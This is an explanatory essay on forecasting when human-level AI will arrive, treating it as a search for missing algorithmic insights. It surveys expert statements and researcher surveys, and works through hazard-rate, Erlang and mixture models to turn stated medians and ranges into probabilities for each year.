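# Forecasting human-level AI from the difficulty of finding the missing algorithm

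## What it means to forecast AI from a missing insight

Human-level AI is a system that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a person. A program that plays chess brilliantly but cannot plan a trip or follow a conversation does not qualify. People have been forecasting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s, many of them by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Other forecasters assume that building it requires an insight nobody has yet had. They often picture this insight as a single key algorithm. Their forecasts then depend largely on how long they expect people to take to find it.

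In an invented but typical case, an expert says that present AI systems lack one idea, and that researchers have even odds of finding it within 15 years. This is a forecast of when the idea will be found. Treating it as a forecast of human-level AI with a median date 15 years away requires assuming that something really is missing, that people can find it, and that everything else the machine needs (hardware, data, engineering) will be ready by then or soon after.

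### What the listener has to grant

Researchers disagree about whether AI today is missing any idea. If larger computers and more of the same work would be enough, the expert's 15-year estimate is for an idea that isn't needed, and human-level AI could come sooner. The number of missing ideas matters too. If human-level AI needs two, and each independently has a 50% chance of being found within 15 years, the chance of having both by then is 25%.

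The claim that people can find the missing idea is easier to defend, at least in a weak form. John McCarthy, the computer scientist widely credited with coining the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI would surely come. In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) reasoned that understanding intelligence is a difficult scientific problem, but that people have solved many such problems. This is a reason to expect success eventually, but not to expect it in 15 years rather than 150, because difficult problems have taken very different lengths of time to solve.

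Forecasters who expect a missing insight tend to pay the least attention to whether everything else will be ready when it arrives. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did address this in a 1961 panel discussion, quoted at length in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). Shannon suspected that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation called for a different type of computer, whose design might require "very penetrating insights". Laboratories were already shrinking components fast, so he thought the hardware would likely be ready if people could solve the theoretical problem within a few years, which would leave the idea as the bottleneck.

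The atom bomb is a standard counterexample. Einstein supplied the initial theory, but the forum post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* points out that the bomb still required a fair amount of basic science and then the Manhattan Project, which involved more than 100,000 people. The first bomb came forty years after Einstein's 1905 paper on mass and energy. AI may need much less time, but if turning the idea into a working system took even five years, the expert's median date for human-level AI would be 20 years away instead of 15.

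Errors in these assumptions can make the forecast too early or too late. It is probably too late if nothing is missing, but it is too early if several ideas are missing or the engineering is slow. So a reader who only suspects that the assumptions are unreliable can't yet tell whether to move the date forward or back.

### Grind and insight

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish between forecasters who expect AI to result from grind, meaning a lot of hard work and money, and those who expect it to need special insights, meaning new and unexpected ideas that open up the field. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) define grind more precisely as applying work and resources to a problem with confidence that these will accomplish the goal. When a problem requires insight, no budget is large enough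 to justify that confidence.

People can estimate grind because they get feedback on it. Armstrong and Sotala draw on psychological research which found that experts do well on tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback. Project management has many of these features. A manager who has completed a dozen projects has seen how accurate a dozen estimates were, and can adjust the next one. Armstrong and Sotala think such people are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take, provided they are not directly involved in it.

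Armstrong and Sotala's example of video games shows that creativity alone does not make a forecast hard. Making a game takes design, art, programming and a good deal of invention, yet the announced publication dates, though often too optimistic, are generally not absurd. Their extreme case of grind is Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Chip engineers have had plenty of new ideas, but Armstrong and Sotala expect the efforts of many engineers in many fields to average out into a fairly predictable curve. Forecasting becomes hard when progress depends on one idea, or a few, because there is nothing to average over.

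Armstrong and Sotala use mathematics to show how hard it is to forecast an insight. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was posed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859 and was still unproved when they wrote. They ask how anyone could estimate when it will be proved, and ask the same about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mathematicians seldom try to date such things. The age of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence, since a problem that has gone unsolved for so long will probably not be solved soon. But any forecast would need much larger error bars than a forecast of grind, because a mathematician who works on the hypothesis for thirty years without success learns almost nothing about how much longer it will take.

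The discovery of a missing insight for AI is harder to forecast than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have a precise statement of what they are trying to prove. Nobody can state the missing insight that precisely, since anyone who could would already have most of it. This makes it hard to judge the search in the usual ways, such as counting the people working on the problem or checking whether a partial result has brought the solution closer. Even the claim that exactly one idea is missing is a guess.

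An idea can be missing without anyone noticing, as happened in early computer chess. McCarthy's draft encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (1978) describes a program by a chess master that considered seven plausible moves, seven replies to each, and so on to a depth of four, which makes 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions. Most of that work was unnecessary, because once a single reply shows a move to be worse than one already examined, the program can skip the other replies. Human players do this without thinking, and the master surely did too, but he did not see that his program lacked the trick. McCarthy expected that the programs of his day lacked other features of human play that would seem just as obvious once somebody pointed them out.

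Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that the difficulty would be smaller if AI could be reached through any one of several different insights. They say this might be the case, but that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming it. If either of two ideas would be enough, and each has a 50% chance of being found within 15 years, the chance of having at least one by then is 75%, compared with a 25% chance of having both.

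Although estimates of grind are better, Armstrong and Sotala argue that a prediction based on grind should be accepted only if the forecaster has made a good case that AI requires nothing else. Their main target is the argument they label "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster picks some property of the brain, such as the number of operations it performs per second, and extends the trend in computing to find the year when machines will match it. Even if the extrapolation is sound, that year is a forecast of AI only if matching the brain's raw power is enough, with no new idea needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often failed to address this condition. They made an exception for whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain and simulate the scan on a computer, because in their view its proponents had argued convincingly that the remaining work is grind.

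In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues concede that the distinction is one of degree. In chess, for example, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota open tournament in 1977 and earned a master's rating, but McCarthy thought the improvement less impressive than it looked, because the program ran on an extremely fast computer and examined hundreds of thousands of positions for each move. He wrote that champion-level play "without excessive computation" would require new ideas. This leaves open that enough computation might achieve champion-level play without the new ideas, in which case they would save money but not be necessary. An expert who says that an idea is missing from AI may mean that no amount of hardware could replace it, or only that replacing it would cost more than anyone can now afford, and a forecaster would want to know which.

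### McCarthy's Einsteins

McCarthy made one of the best-known early estimates of this kind. Muehlhauser, who went back to the original sources for many old AI forecasts, found it in a 1977 article. McCarthy said there that further progress needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He thought it would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and would take five to 500 years.

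The figures vary between accounts. Markoff's (2011) New York Times obituary of McCarthy gives 1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1981 that McCarthy had given a range of four to 400 years. The 1977 wording is more likely to be accurate because a journalist reported it at the time, but the decimals matter little and were presumably a joke.

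The structure of the estimate is more serious. McCarthy separated insight from grind 35 years before Armstrong and Sotala named them, put them in order, and thought the insight was the larger part. He also knew roughly what was missing. He wrote in the encyclopedia draft that all existing programs lacked any general view of the world and of actions and events, and that human-level intelligence would remain far off until a breakthrough came in that area. This gives researchers an area to search, but it is far from a statement they could try to prove, as they could with a conjecture.

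McCarthy's range of years conveys how uncertain he was, but it is hard to use because the upper end is a hundred times the lower and he attached no probabilities to any part of it. A reader who wants a single number could take the arithmetic mean, about 250 years, or the geometric mean, 50 years, and the quotation gives no reason to prefer either. The invented expert's "even odds within 15 years" requires much more knowledge, which perhaps nobody has, but a forecaster can calculate with it.

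### Terms for turning such opinions into forecasts

The expert's 15 years is a half-life, the time by which a problem has even odds of being solved. The hazard rate is the chance that researchers will find the idea in the next year, given that they haven't found it already. It can rise as more people join the search, or fall as they use up the promising approaches.

The expert also needs a basis for the number. An expert taking the inside view lists what current systems cannot do and judges from the technical details how long each gap will take to close. The outside view sets those details aside and bases the estimate on how long people took to make comparable discoveries. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some domains. They also warn that forecasters often use it without saying so, and seldom justify the comparison beyond saying that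 the cases are broadly similar.

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. For a missing idea in AI, it might be famous mathematical conjectures, whose solution times are on record. The base rate is how often, or how fast, the event happened within that class. If mathematicians had settled 20 of 100 such conjectures within 15 years of their statement, the 15-year base rate would be 20%.

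Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field, and they expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months. Armstrong and colleagues suggest, while admitting that this is their own reconstruction, that the organisers were implicitly taking an outside view. The organisers had spent their careers turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and intelligence looked to them like another such problem, which gave them grounds to expect rapid progress. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also took an outside view, but his reference class was the field's own projects. He saw them start with quick successes and lofty claims and then run into unexpected difficulties, which gave him grounds to expect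 the next project to stall.

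## What experts say is missing and how long they give it

Since September 2025, several leading AI researchers have said in interviews and talks what they think current systems lack, and some have estimated how many years closing the gap will take. Their accounts of what is missing overlap a good deal, but their estimates range from one to 20 years. Most speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to human-level AI, though some use it for something more demanding.

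### What they say is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), gives one of the fullest arguments. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that today's models generalize far worse than people do, meaning that they apply less of what they learn to new situations. Patel split this into two problems. Models need many more examples than people do, and they are also harder to teach, because a junior researcher picks up a way of working by talking with a mentor, while engineers usually have to create a series of tasks with checkable answers to train a model.

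Sutskever thinks the cause is a learning principle that people have and machines lack. He accepts that people learn to walk and recognise objects quickly only because evolution prepared them for it over millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people learn those reliably too, so he concludes that the brain probably has a better general method of learning. The argument weakens if mathematics and programming draw on older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning, that evolution did have time to shape. Even if the argument is right, it shows that a better method exists but gives little indication of how hard that method is to find. Sutskever said he had opinions about the principle but could not discuss them, since companies no longer share such ideas freely, so outsiders can't judge how close he is.

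Yann LeCun thinks AI lacks an understanding of the physical world. LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, a design still common in image recognition, and led AI research at Meta for 12 years before founding a company called AMI. In a July 2026 talk in Paris, he called large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) useful but unable to reach real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He wants to build "world models", which represent how the world behaves and can predict what will happen next.

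LeCun already has a candidate for the missing idea. In September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), he presented his Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, at Sciences Po in Paris. Whereas an LLM learns mainly to predict the next word, a JEPA system builds an internal representation of its surroundings to anticipate how they will change. If LeCun is right, researchers may already have the main idea, and the remaining wait depends on whether it works at scale and how much engineering it takes.

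Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until 2026, rejects LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that he was sure large models like today's would be a key component of AGI but unsure whether they would be the only one. The gaps he listed were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can consider at once, and long-term planning. A system that learns continually keeps changing as it gains experience, whereas a current chatbot can look up a fact on the web but its model stays the same afterwards. Hassabis pointed out that DeepMind's game-playing programs had already done some of this, though games are much simpler than the real world and nobody knows whether the techniques will work there.

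Two other researchers made related complaints on Patel's podcast in the autumn of 2025. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued that LLMs imitate what people have written, have no goal in the world, and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could not learn continually, used computers poorly, and were not yet intelligent enough.

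Nearly all of these researchers mention poor learning from experience. They may be describing different aspects of one missing idea. But "learning" may also be broad enough to cover several unrelated problems, in which case they agree less than they seem to.

### How many ideas that makes

Hassabis is the only one who gave Kantrowitz's kind of interviewer a count: "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs".

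He named at least four gaps, so he must expect one breakthrough to close several of them, or known methods to close the rest. He also said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, though if pushed he would bet against it. His estimate is therefore best read as zero, one or two breakthroughs, but probably not zero.

Sutskever speaks of "some machine learning principle", in the singular. He also gave better value functions as an example of an improvement that would not count as a missing insight. A value function is a running estimate of how well one is doing, which lets a learner driver notice a mistake before an instructor points it out. Sutskever expects better value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks researchers could get the same results without them, just more slowly. A forecaster should not count such improvements as missing insights, since more money can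 replace them.

It is harder to tell how many advances LeCun thinks are missing. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"* reports that he said, while still at Meta, that dog-like or cat-like intelligence would come before human-like intelligence. This suggests more than one step, but the later steps may need only more of the same work. The problems on Karpathy's list seem to need long, steady work. He called them difficult but tractable, and did not single out one idea that would solve them.

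### How long they give it

| Researcher | What is missing | How many ideas | Time given | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Goals, learning from experience | Not stated | None | September 2025 |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, computer use, general ability | Several problems, no single idea | About 10 years | October 2025 |
| Sutskever | Reliable generalization | Apparently one | 5 to 20 years | November 2025 |
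| Hassabis | Continual learning, memory, planning | Probably one or two | 5 to 10 years, cut to 2 to 3 by October | January 2026 |
| Amodei | No new idea needed | None | 1 to 2 years | January 2026 |
| LeCun | A model of the physical world | Not stated | None reported | July and September 2026 |

Patel asked Sutskever when to expect a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result, and Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years. He gave no reason for this range and did not say how likely he thought the date was to fall inside it. He described the system as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Human-level AI as a finished product would therefore arrive some time after such a learner, although many copies learning at once might make that time short.

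Sutskever thinks that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. The researchers behind AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, trained it on two graphics processors. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's LLMs, used no more than 64 in any experiment. If the next idea takes as little computing power to test, a shortage of hardware won't delay its discovery much. But Sutskever also complained that the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. If he's right, fewer people are searching for the missing insight than the number working in AI would suggest.

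Karpathy gave a loose basis for his estimate of a decade. He said that he had spent about 15 years in the field and seen how other people's predictions turned out, and that his intuition settled on roughly ten years. This is a kind of outside view, with his own career as the reference class. LeCun's "clearly not in the next 5 years" sets only a lower limit. By early 2025 he was speaking of "several years", which is compatible with that limit but adds little to it.

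Hassabis has changed his date more often than any of the others, and in both directions. In the autumn of 2024 he said AGI might come in as little as ten years. By January 2025 he said three to five years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he was back to five to ten years in December 2025, the range he repeated to Kantrowitz a month later. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, give or take a year, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* on the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). In October 2026 he cut this to two to three years, in the interview published as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

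In calendar years, his estimate went from 2028 to 2030 (three to five years from January 2025), to 2031 to 2036 (five to ten years from January 2026), and then to late 2028 to late 2029 (two to three years from October 2026). His newest window therefore lies inside the one he gave 21 months earlier. Headlines about a shrinking timeline omit this because they compare the latest estimate only with the one before it.

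Some of the movement may come from the definition. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI must show every cognitive capability people have, including the creativity needed to devise general relativity or a new genre of art, and must have physical skill as well. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, notes that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for such intelligence. This standard is much stricter than human-level AI, which on his view should therefore come earlier. That same week in January 2026, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Even odds by 2030 are hard to reconcile with a range that starts in 2031, unless he had an easier target in mind on the panel or was speaking loosely on one of the two occasions.

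It is also unclear whether Hassabis still thinks one or two breakthroughs are needed. In April 2026 he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved, and named computing power as the largest bottleneck. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to the progress of AI agents, which companies have made largely by extending present methods. He may now think that fewer breakthroughs are needed, or that researchers will find them sooner. The first would make his estimate depend less on the search for breakthroughs, while the second would leave it as dependent on the search as before.

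### The case that nothing is missing

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, shared the Davos panel with Hassabis and expected AGI within one to two years. His reason was that models that are good at programming and AI research help build the next models, which are better at both. Hassabis agreed that programming and mathematics are relatively easy to automate, because a computer can check the answers. He thought progress in the natural sciences would be slower, since someone has to come up with the hypothesis and test it in a laboratory. If the loop of models helping to build better models could not produce AGI on its own, he thought the missing ingredients would include world models and continual learning.

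Amodei's loop would matter even if an idea is missing. AI systems might find the idea, or help people find it much faster. In that case, the time people took to make earlier discoveries would be a poor guide to how long this one will take.

People who think present methods are enough can also point to gaps that closed without a new insight. In 2022 LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. He believed that no text explains this obvious fact, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this. LeCun had mistaken a problem that more training could fix for one that needed a different kind of system. His broader claim could still be true, since answering a question about a table in words doesn't show that a system can act competently in a real room.

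Other gaps have lasted longer. Hassabis named planning and long-term memory as missing in January 2025 and named both again a year later, despite rapid progress in other areas. Although a year is not long, a gap that remains after a year of heavy spending is better evidence for a missing idea than a newly noticed one.

Sutskever doubts that scaling present systems up a hundredfold would transform what they can do. He told Patel that companies will run out of text for the first stage of training, so they have moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing for relatively little learning. He expects the current approach to make some progress and then "peter out", though companies might still earn enormous revenues from it. He sounded more optimistic in 2023, when he thought LLMs were unlikely to disappoint economically and that unreliability would be the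 most likely reason if they did.

The two camps may disagree less than they appear to. If researchers find a much better way of using the same computers, some people will call it scaling and others will call it a new idea. Sutskever said the line between the two becomes ambiguous. The same piece of work could therefore fit both Amodei's view that no breakthrough is needed and Hassabis's view that one or two are.

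### What the experts stand to gain

Each side has a financial interest in its answer. SSI has raised $3 billion and LeCun's AMI a reported $1 billion. Neither can outspend the largest companies, so their investors have to believe that better ideas will matter more than greater computing power. Anthropic and Google spend heavily on computing, which would be harder to justify to their investors if human-level AI were far off.

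The experts question each other's motives. When asked about a suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the world had more or less passed AGI already, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He also thought it fair to ask why a company that believed AGI was close would bother with advertising. According to Alliancy, LeCun thinks Amodei's call to slow the race towards more powerful models is partly a way to look ethical. Hassabis admits to a different kind of motive. Tom's Guide reports that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

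An incentive alone is weak evidence that someone is wrong, because people also join or found companies that fit what they already believe. LeCun said language was not enough while he still worked at Meta, which was building its own LLMs, so his new company can't be the source of that opinion. Incentives can more easily influence the date someone gives than the gap they describe, because other researchers can check whether models learn continually, but nobody can check "two to three years" until the years have passed.

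Selection bias is harder to correct for. Interviewers seek out founders and heads of laboratories, who have usually staked their careers on a definite view of what will work. Researchers with no strong opinion about AGI are unlikely to be invited onto a two-hour podcast, but surveys reach more of them.

### Surveys of researchers

For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. This is the survey question closest to whether an insight is missing, and 76% of the 475 respondents thought success unlikely or very unlikely. About two-thirds of respondents worked at universities, where few people have enough computing power to compete at scaling and where research matters more if new ideas are needed. They also answered before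 most of the progress with agents that seems to have changed Hassabis's view.

The 76% is the share of respondents who thought scaling was unlikely to succeed, not the probability that an idea is missing. Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of success would probably call success unlikely, but still thinks there is a fair chance that nothing is missing. The question also didn't define "current approach", so two respondents with the same expectations could have answered differently.

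AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers about AI timelines since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the October 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those invited. The main question was when, assuming science continues without major disruption, "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than human-level AI because it also covers physical tasks and cost. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2042 in the survey conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

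*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a later date from a more recent survey. Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median year of 2050 for AGI. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

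The experts' 2050 estimate is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the year with even odds is somewhat later. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people. The panel and the AI Impacts survey also differed in participants, definitions and conditions, so the gap between 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 doesn't show that experts grew more cautious between the surveys.

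### How the wording moves the dates

AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording by randomly giving respondents different versions of the question. It asks some when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and others how likely it is within a given number of years. Consistent respondents would give the same forecast either way, but people asked for a probability tend to give later ones. In the 2016 survey, the median answer to the first version was 40 years, but people asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30% instead of 50%.

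Assuming a constant hazard rate, that difference amounts to about 38 years, because a 30% chance within 40 years implies a 50% chance within about 78 years, compared with 40 years in the other version. A rate that rises over time would make the gap smaller.

The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in the 2023 survey, the 50% year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

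Nobody knows for certain why the occupation version produced a later date. It first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and then asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that "every task" leaves vague. If so, the later date reflects more thought. But respondents may also have fixated on one job that is hard to automate, or confused what machines can do with what employers will let them do, although the question asked only about the first.

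These gaps are larger than most of the changes between surveys. The five-year shift from 2047 to 2042 is still informative if AI Impacts asked the same question in the same way, because the wording should bias both results similarly. The dates themselves are much less reliable, since researchers who give answers 69 years apart to nearly the same question probably don't have a settled date in mind.

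### What a date leaves out

Suppose two researchers both answer 2045, so the survey records them as agreeing. One thinks nothing is missing but companies will need two decades to build the hardware and make the systems reliable. The other expects someone to find a missing idea around 2035 and engineers to need ten more years. If a laboratory announced tomorrow that it had solved continual learning, the second researcher should move the date years earlier, while the first might hardly change it.

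Combining the AAAI result with the dates doesn't fill this gap. People who doubt that scaling will be enough may still expect human-level AI by the 2040s if they think the missing idea will be fairly easy to find, or in the 2060s if they think it will be hard. To distinguish these views, a survey would have to ask the same people about the missing ideas, the engineering and the date.

Even then, most respondents would be guessing about a kind of event they have never seen. The economist Robin Hanson has asked researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, a question closer to what they know at first hand.

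## Turning an expert's estimate into a probability for each year

An expert who gives even odds of human-level AI within 15 years has specified only one point in a forecast. Someone planning for it may care more about the chance that it arrives within five years, or that it takes fifty. To estimate those chances, a forecaster has to make assumptions about whether the search's chance of success stays the same from year to year, how many ideas people need, and whether anything else could delay them. Two experts with the same median can therefore disagree widely about the other years.

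### One idea at a constant rate

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. Researchers who haven't found the idea yet are exactly as likely to find it next year as they were in their first year of looking. The chance that the idea is still missing then halves every 15 years, from 100% today to 50% after 15 years, 25% after 30 and 12.5% after 45. If m is the median, the chance that someone has found the idea by year t is:

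P(found by t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

With m = 15, the chance is 37% within 10 years, 75% within 30 and 90% within 50. Setting t to one year gives the hazard rate, about 4.5%.

The chance that the discovery falls in a particular calendar year also starts at 4.5%, but it shrinks for later years because someone may already have found the idea. For the sixteenth year it is about 2.3%, since there is only a 50% chance that no one has found it by then. The most likely single year is therefore the next one, even though the median is 15 years away.

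Reversing the formula gives a median for experts who state a probability instead of a date. A chance p within t years implies a median of t / log2(1/(1 − p)) years. For example, a 20% chance within 10 years implies a median of 31 years.

A constant rate suits a search in which people learn almost nothing from failure, as with the Riemann hypothesis. But it implies that success could come immediately, which many experts don't believe. If LeCun's "clearly not in the next 5 years" means a chance of 5% or less, a constant rate would put his median at least 68 years away, much longer than the "several years" he later mentioned. So he must have in mind a process that can't finish early, probably because it has more than one step.

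### Several ideas

Suppose human-level AI needs two ideas, each with a median of 15 years on its own. If separate groups look for both at once, the chance of having both by year t is the one-idea chance multiplied by itself. The wait is longer if researchers can't start on the second idea until they have the first, perhaps because the second is about how to use it. For two ideas in turn, let x = 0.693t/m, where m is the median for each one. The chance of having both by year t is then:

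P(both by t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x)

For three ideas in turn, the bracket becomes 1 + x + x²/2. Statisticians call this family of curves Erlang distributions.

| What people need | Within 10 years | Within 15 years | Within 30 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two ideas | 60% | 75% | 94% | 7.5 years |
| One idea | 37% | 50% | 75% | 15 years |
| Two ideas, sought at the same time | 14% | 25% | 56% | 27 years |
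| Two ideas, one after the other | 8% | 15% | 40% | 36 years |
| Three ideas, one after the other | 1% | 3% | 16% | 58 years |

When two ideas must be found one after the other, each with a median wait of 15 years, the median total wait is 36 years rather than 30 because some searches take a very long time. These long searches raise the average wait for a single idea to about 22 years, and two searches are quite likely to include at least one long one.

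Needing a second idea affects the early years most. The chance of success in the first year drops from 4.5% if one idea is missing to about 0.1% if two must be found one after the other, because researchers would have to find both within months. A forecaster who is unsure whether one or two ideas are missing, as Hassabis was in January 2026, should therefore be much less sure about the next few years than about the next fifty.

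Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years, with a median of about 2075. He defines AGI as a system that can affect the world as much as humanity does, by working things out as people do, which is more than human-level AI requires. He has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he suggests that a proper model might start from a mixture of Erlang distributions, because he thinks many insights have to come in sequence and doesn't know how many are left.

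His numbers fit that picture. A single idea with a 50-year median would have a 13% chance of being found within 10 years and a 19% chance within 15, both above his range. If two ideas had to be found one after the other, each with a median of about 21 years, the overall median would still be 50 years, but the chance of finding both would be about 5% within 10 years and 9% within 15.

### What a range implies

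Experts often give a range instead of a median, and its width is informative. A common convention treats the range as an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later. Under a constant hazard rate, the top of the interval is always about 22 times the bottom, so an expert who puts the bottom at 5 years has to put the top at about 109.

Few experts give ranges that wide. "5 to 25 years" spans a factor of five, which is far too narrow for a single lucky find. If the work takes two equal steps, one after the other, the top of the range is 7.3 times the bottom, and with three steps it is 4.8 times. So "5 to 25 years" fits roughly three steps, each with a median of a little over three years. With ten steps the factor falls to 2.3 because slow and quick steps tend to cancel out, which is why work made up of many small steps is predictable.

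But the width of the interval alone can't prove that an expert expects three ideas. A single idea with a median of about six years, followed by four years of engineering, gives the same interval. The engineering rules out the first four years and adds little to the long waits. A forecaster would have to ask the expert which of these they meant.

Sutskever's "5 to 20" years is harder to interpret because he gave no probability. A constant hazard rate can put at most 47% of the probability between 5 and 20 years, whatever the median. If he was more than 47% confident in that range, he must have been allowing for several steps or for time to build the system, or he knew something about the search that made an early or a very late success unlikely.

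McCarthy's range of five to 500 years has the opposite problem, because it is too wide to be an 80% interval for the time needed to find one idea at a known rate. Adding steps would only narrow the interval. A range that wide makes sense if the forecaster doesn't know how hard the problem is.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Suppose a forecaster thinks the missing idea is equally likely to be easy to find, with a median time of 5 years, or hard, with a median of 50. The chance of finding it within ten years is 75% in the easy case and 13% in the hard one, so the forecaster's overall probability is the average, 44%.

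Suppose ten years pass and nobody has found the algorithm. About 25 out of 100 easy problems would still be unsolved, compared with about 87 out of 100 hard ones. The probability that an unsolved problem is hard is therefore 87/112, or about 78%. The hazard rate falls from 7.2% at the start to 4.0% because the forecaster now has more reason to think the problem is hard, even though its difficulty has not changed.

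The forecaster's median date was 13 years away at the start, but after ten years of failure it is another 32 years away. Critics of AI forecasting often point out that human-level AI always seems to stay the same distance away, or even to recede. A receding date can be a sign of careless forecasting, but a careful forecaster should also report one after a long failure if the difficulty was uncertain to begin with.

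The mixture also produces very wide ranges. Its 80% interval runs from about 1.4 to 116 years, which is a factor of about 80, compared with a factor of 100 for McCarthy's range.

Real forecasters would consider many levels of difficulty between easy and hard. The simplest way to do this is Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating the chance of success after a run of failures. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy applies a more general version of the rule to AGI.

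### More people searching

A growing field might raise the hazard rate. If the rate grows by 10% a year, the opening case's 15-year median falls to about 9 years, because by then researchers have done as much searching as they would in 15 years at today's pace. Growth matters more for harder problems because the field has longer to expand. At the same growth rate, a 50-year median falls to about 18 years.

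However, an expert who says 15 years may already expect the field to grow. If so, a forecaster who adds growth counts it twice, so it helps to ask the expert whether the estimate assumes today's level of effort.

The calculation also assumes that extra researchers raise the hazard rate. Anders Sandberg doubted that they raise it in proportion to their number. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, he argued that 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. Some insights are very rare, and researchers have to design an experiment, run it and see the results before they know what to try next. If the hazard rate were proportional to the number of researchers, the two groups would have the same chance of success. If it rose only with the square root of their number, the larger group would get through about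 a third as much of the search in one year as the smaller group would in ten. A field would then have to grow by 21% a year to raise its hazard rate by 10% a year.

### Waiting for hardware

Human-level AI requires both the missing idea and an affordable computer that can run it, so it arrives at the later of the two dates. If the two dates are independent, the chance of having human-level AI by year t is the chance of having the idea by then multiplied by the chance of having the hardware by then. If the idea and the computer each have a median arrival time of 15 years, the median for human-level AI is 27 years, the same as for two ideas sought at the same time.

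The calculation is simpler when the hardware date is known. If the hardware is certain to be ready in 10 years, the expert's median stays at 15 years, but the probability of human-level AI in each of the first 10 years drops to zero. If the hardware takes 20 years, there is a 60% chance that someone will have found the idea by then, so the median for human-level AI is exactly 20 years.

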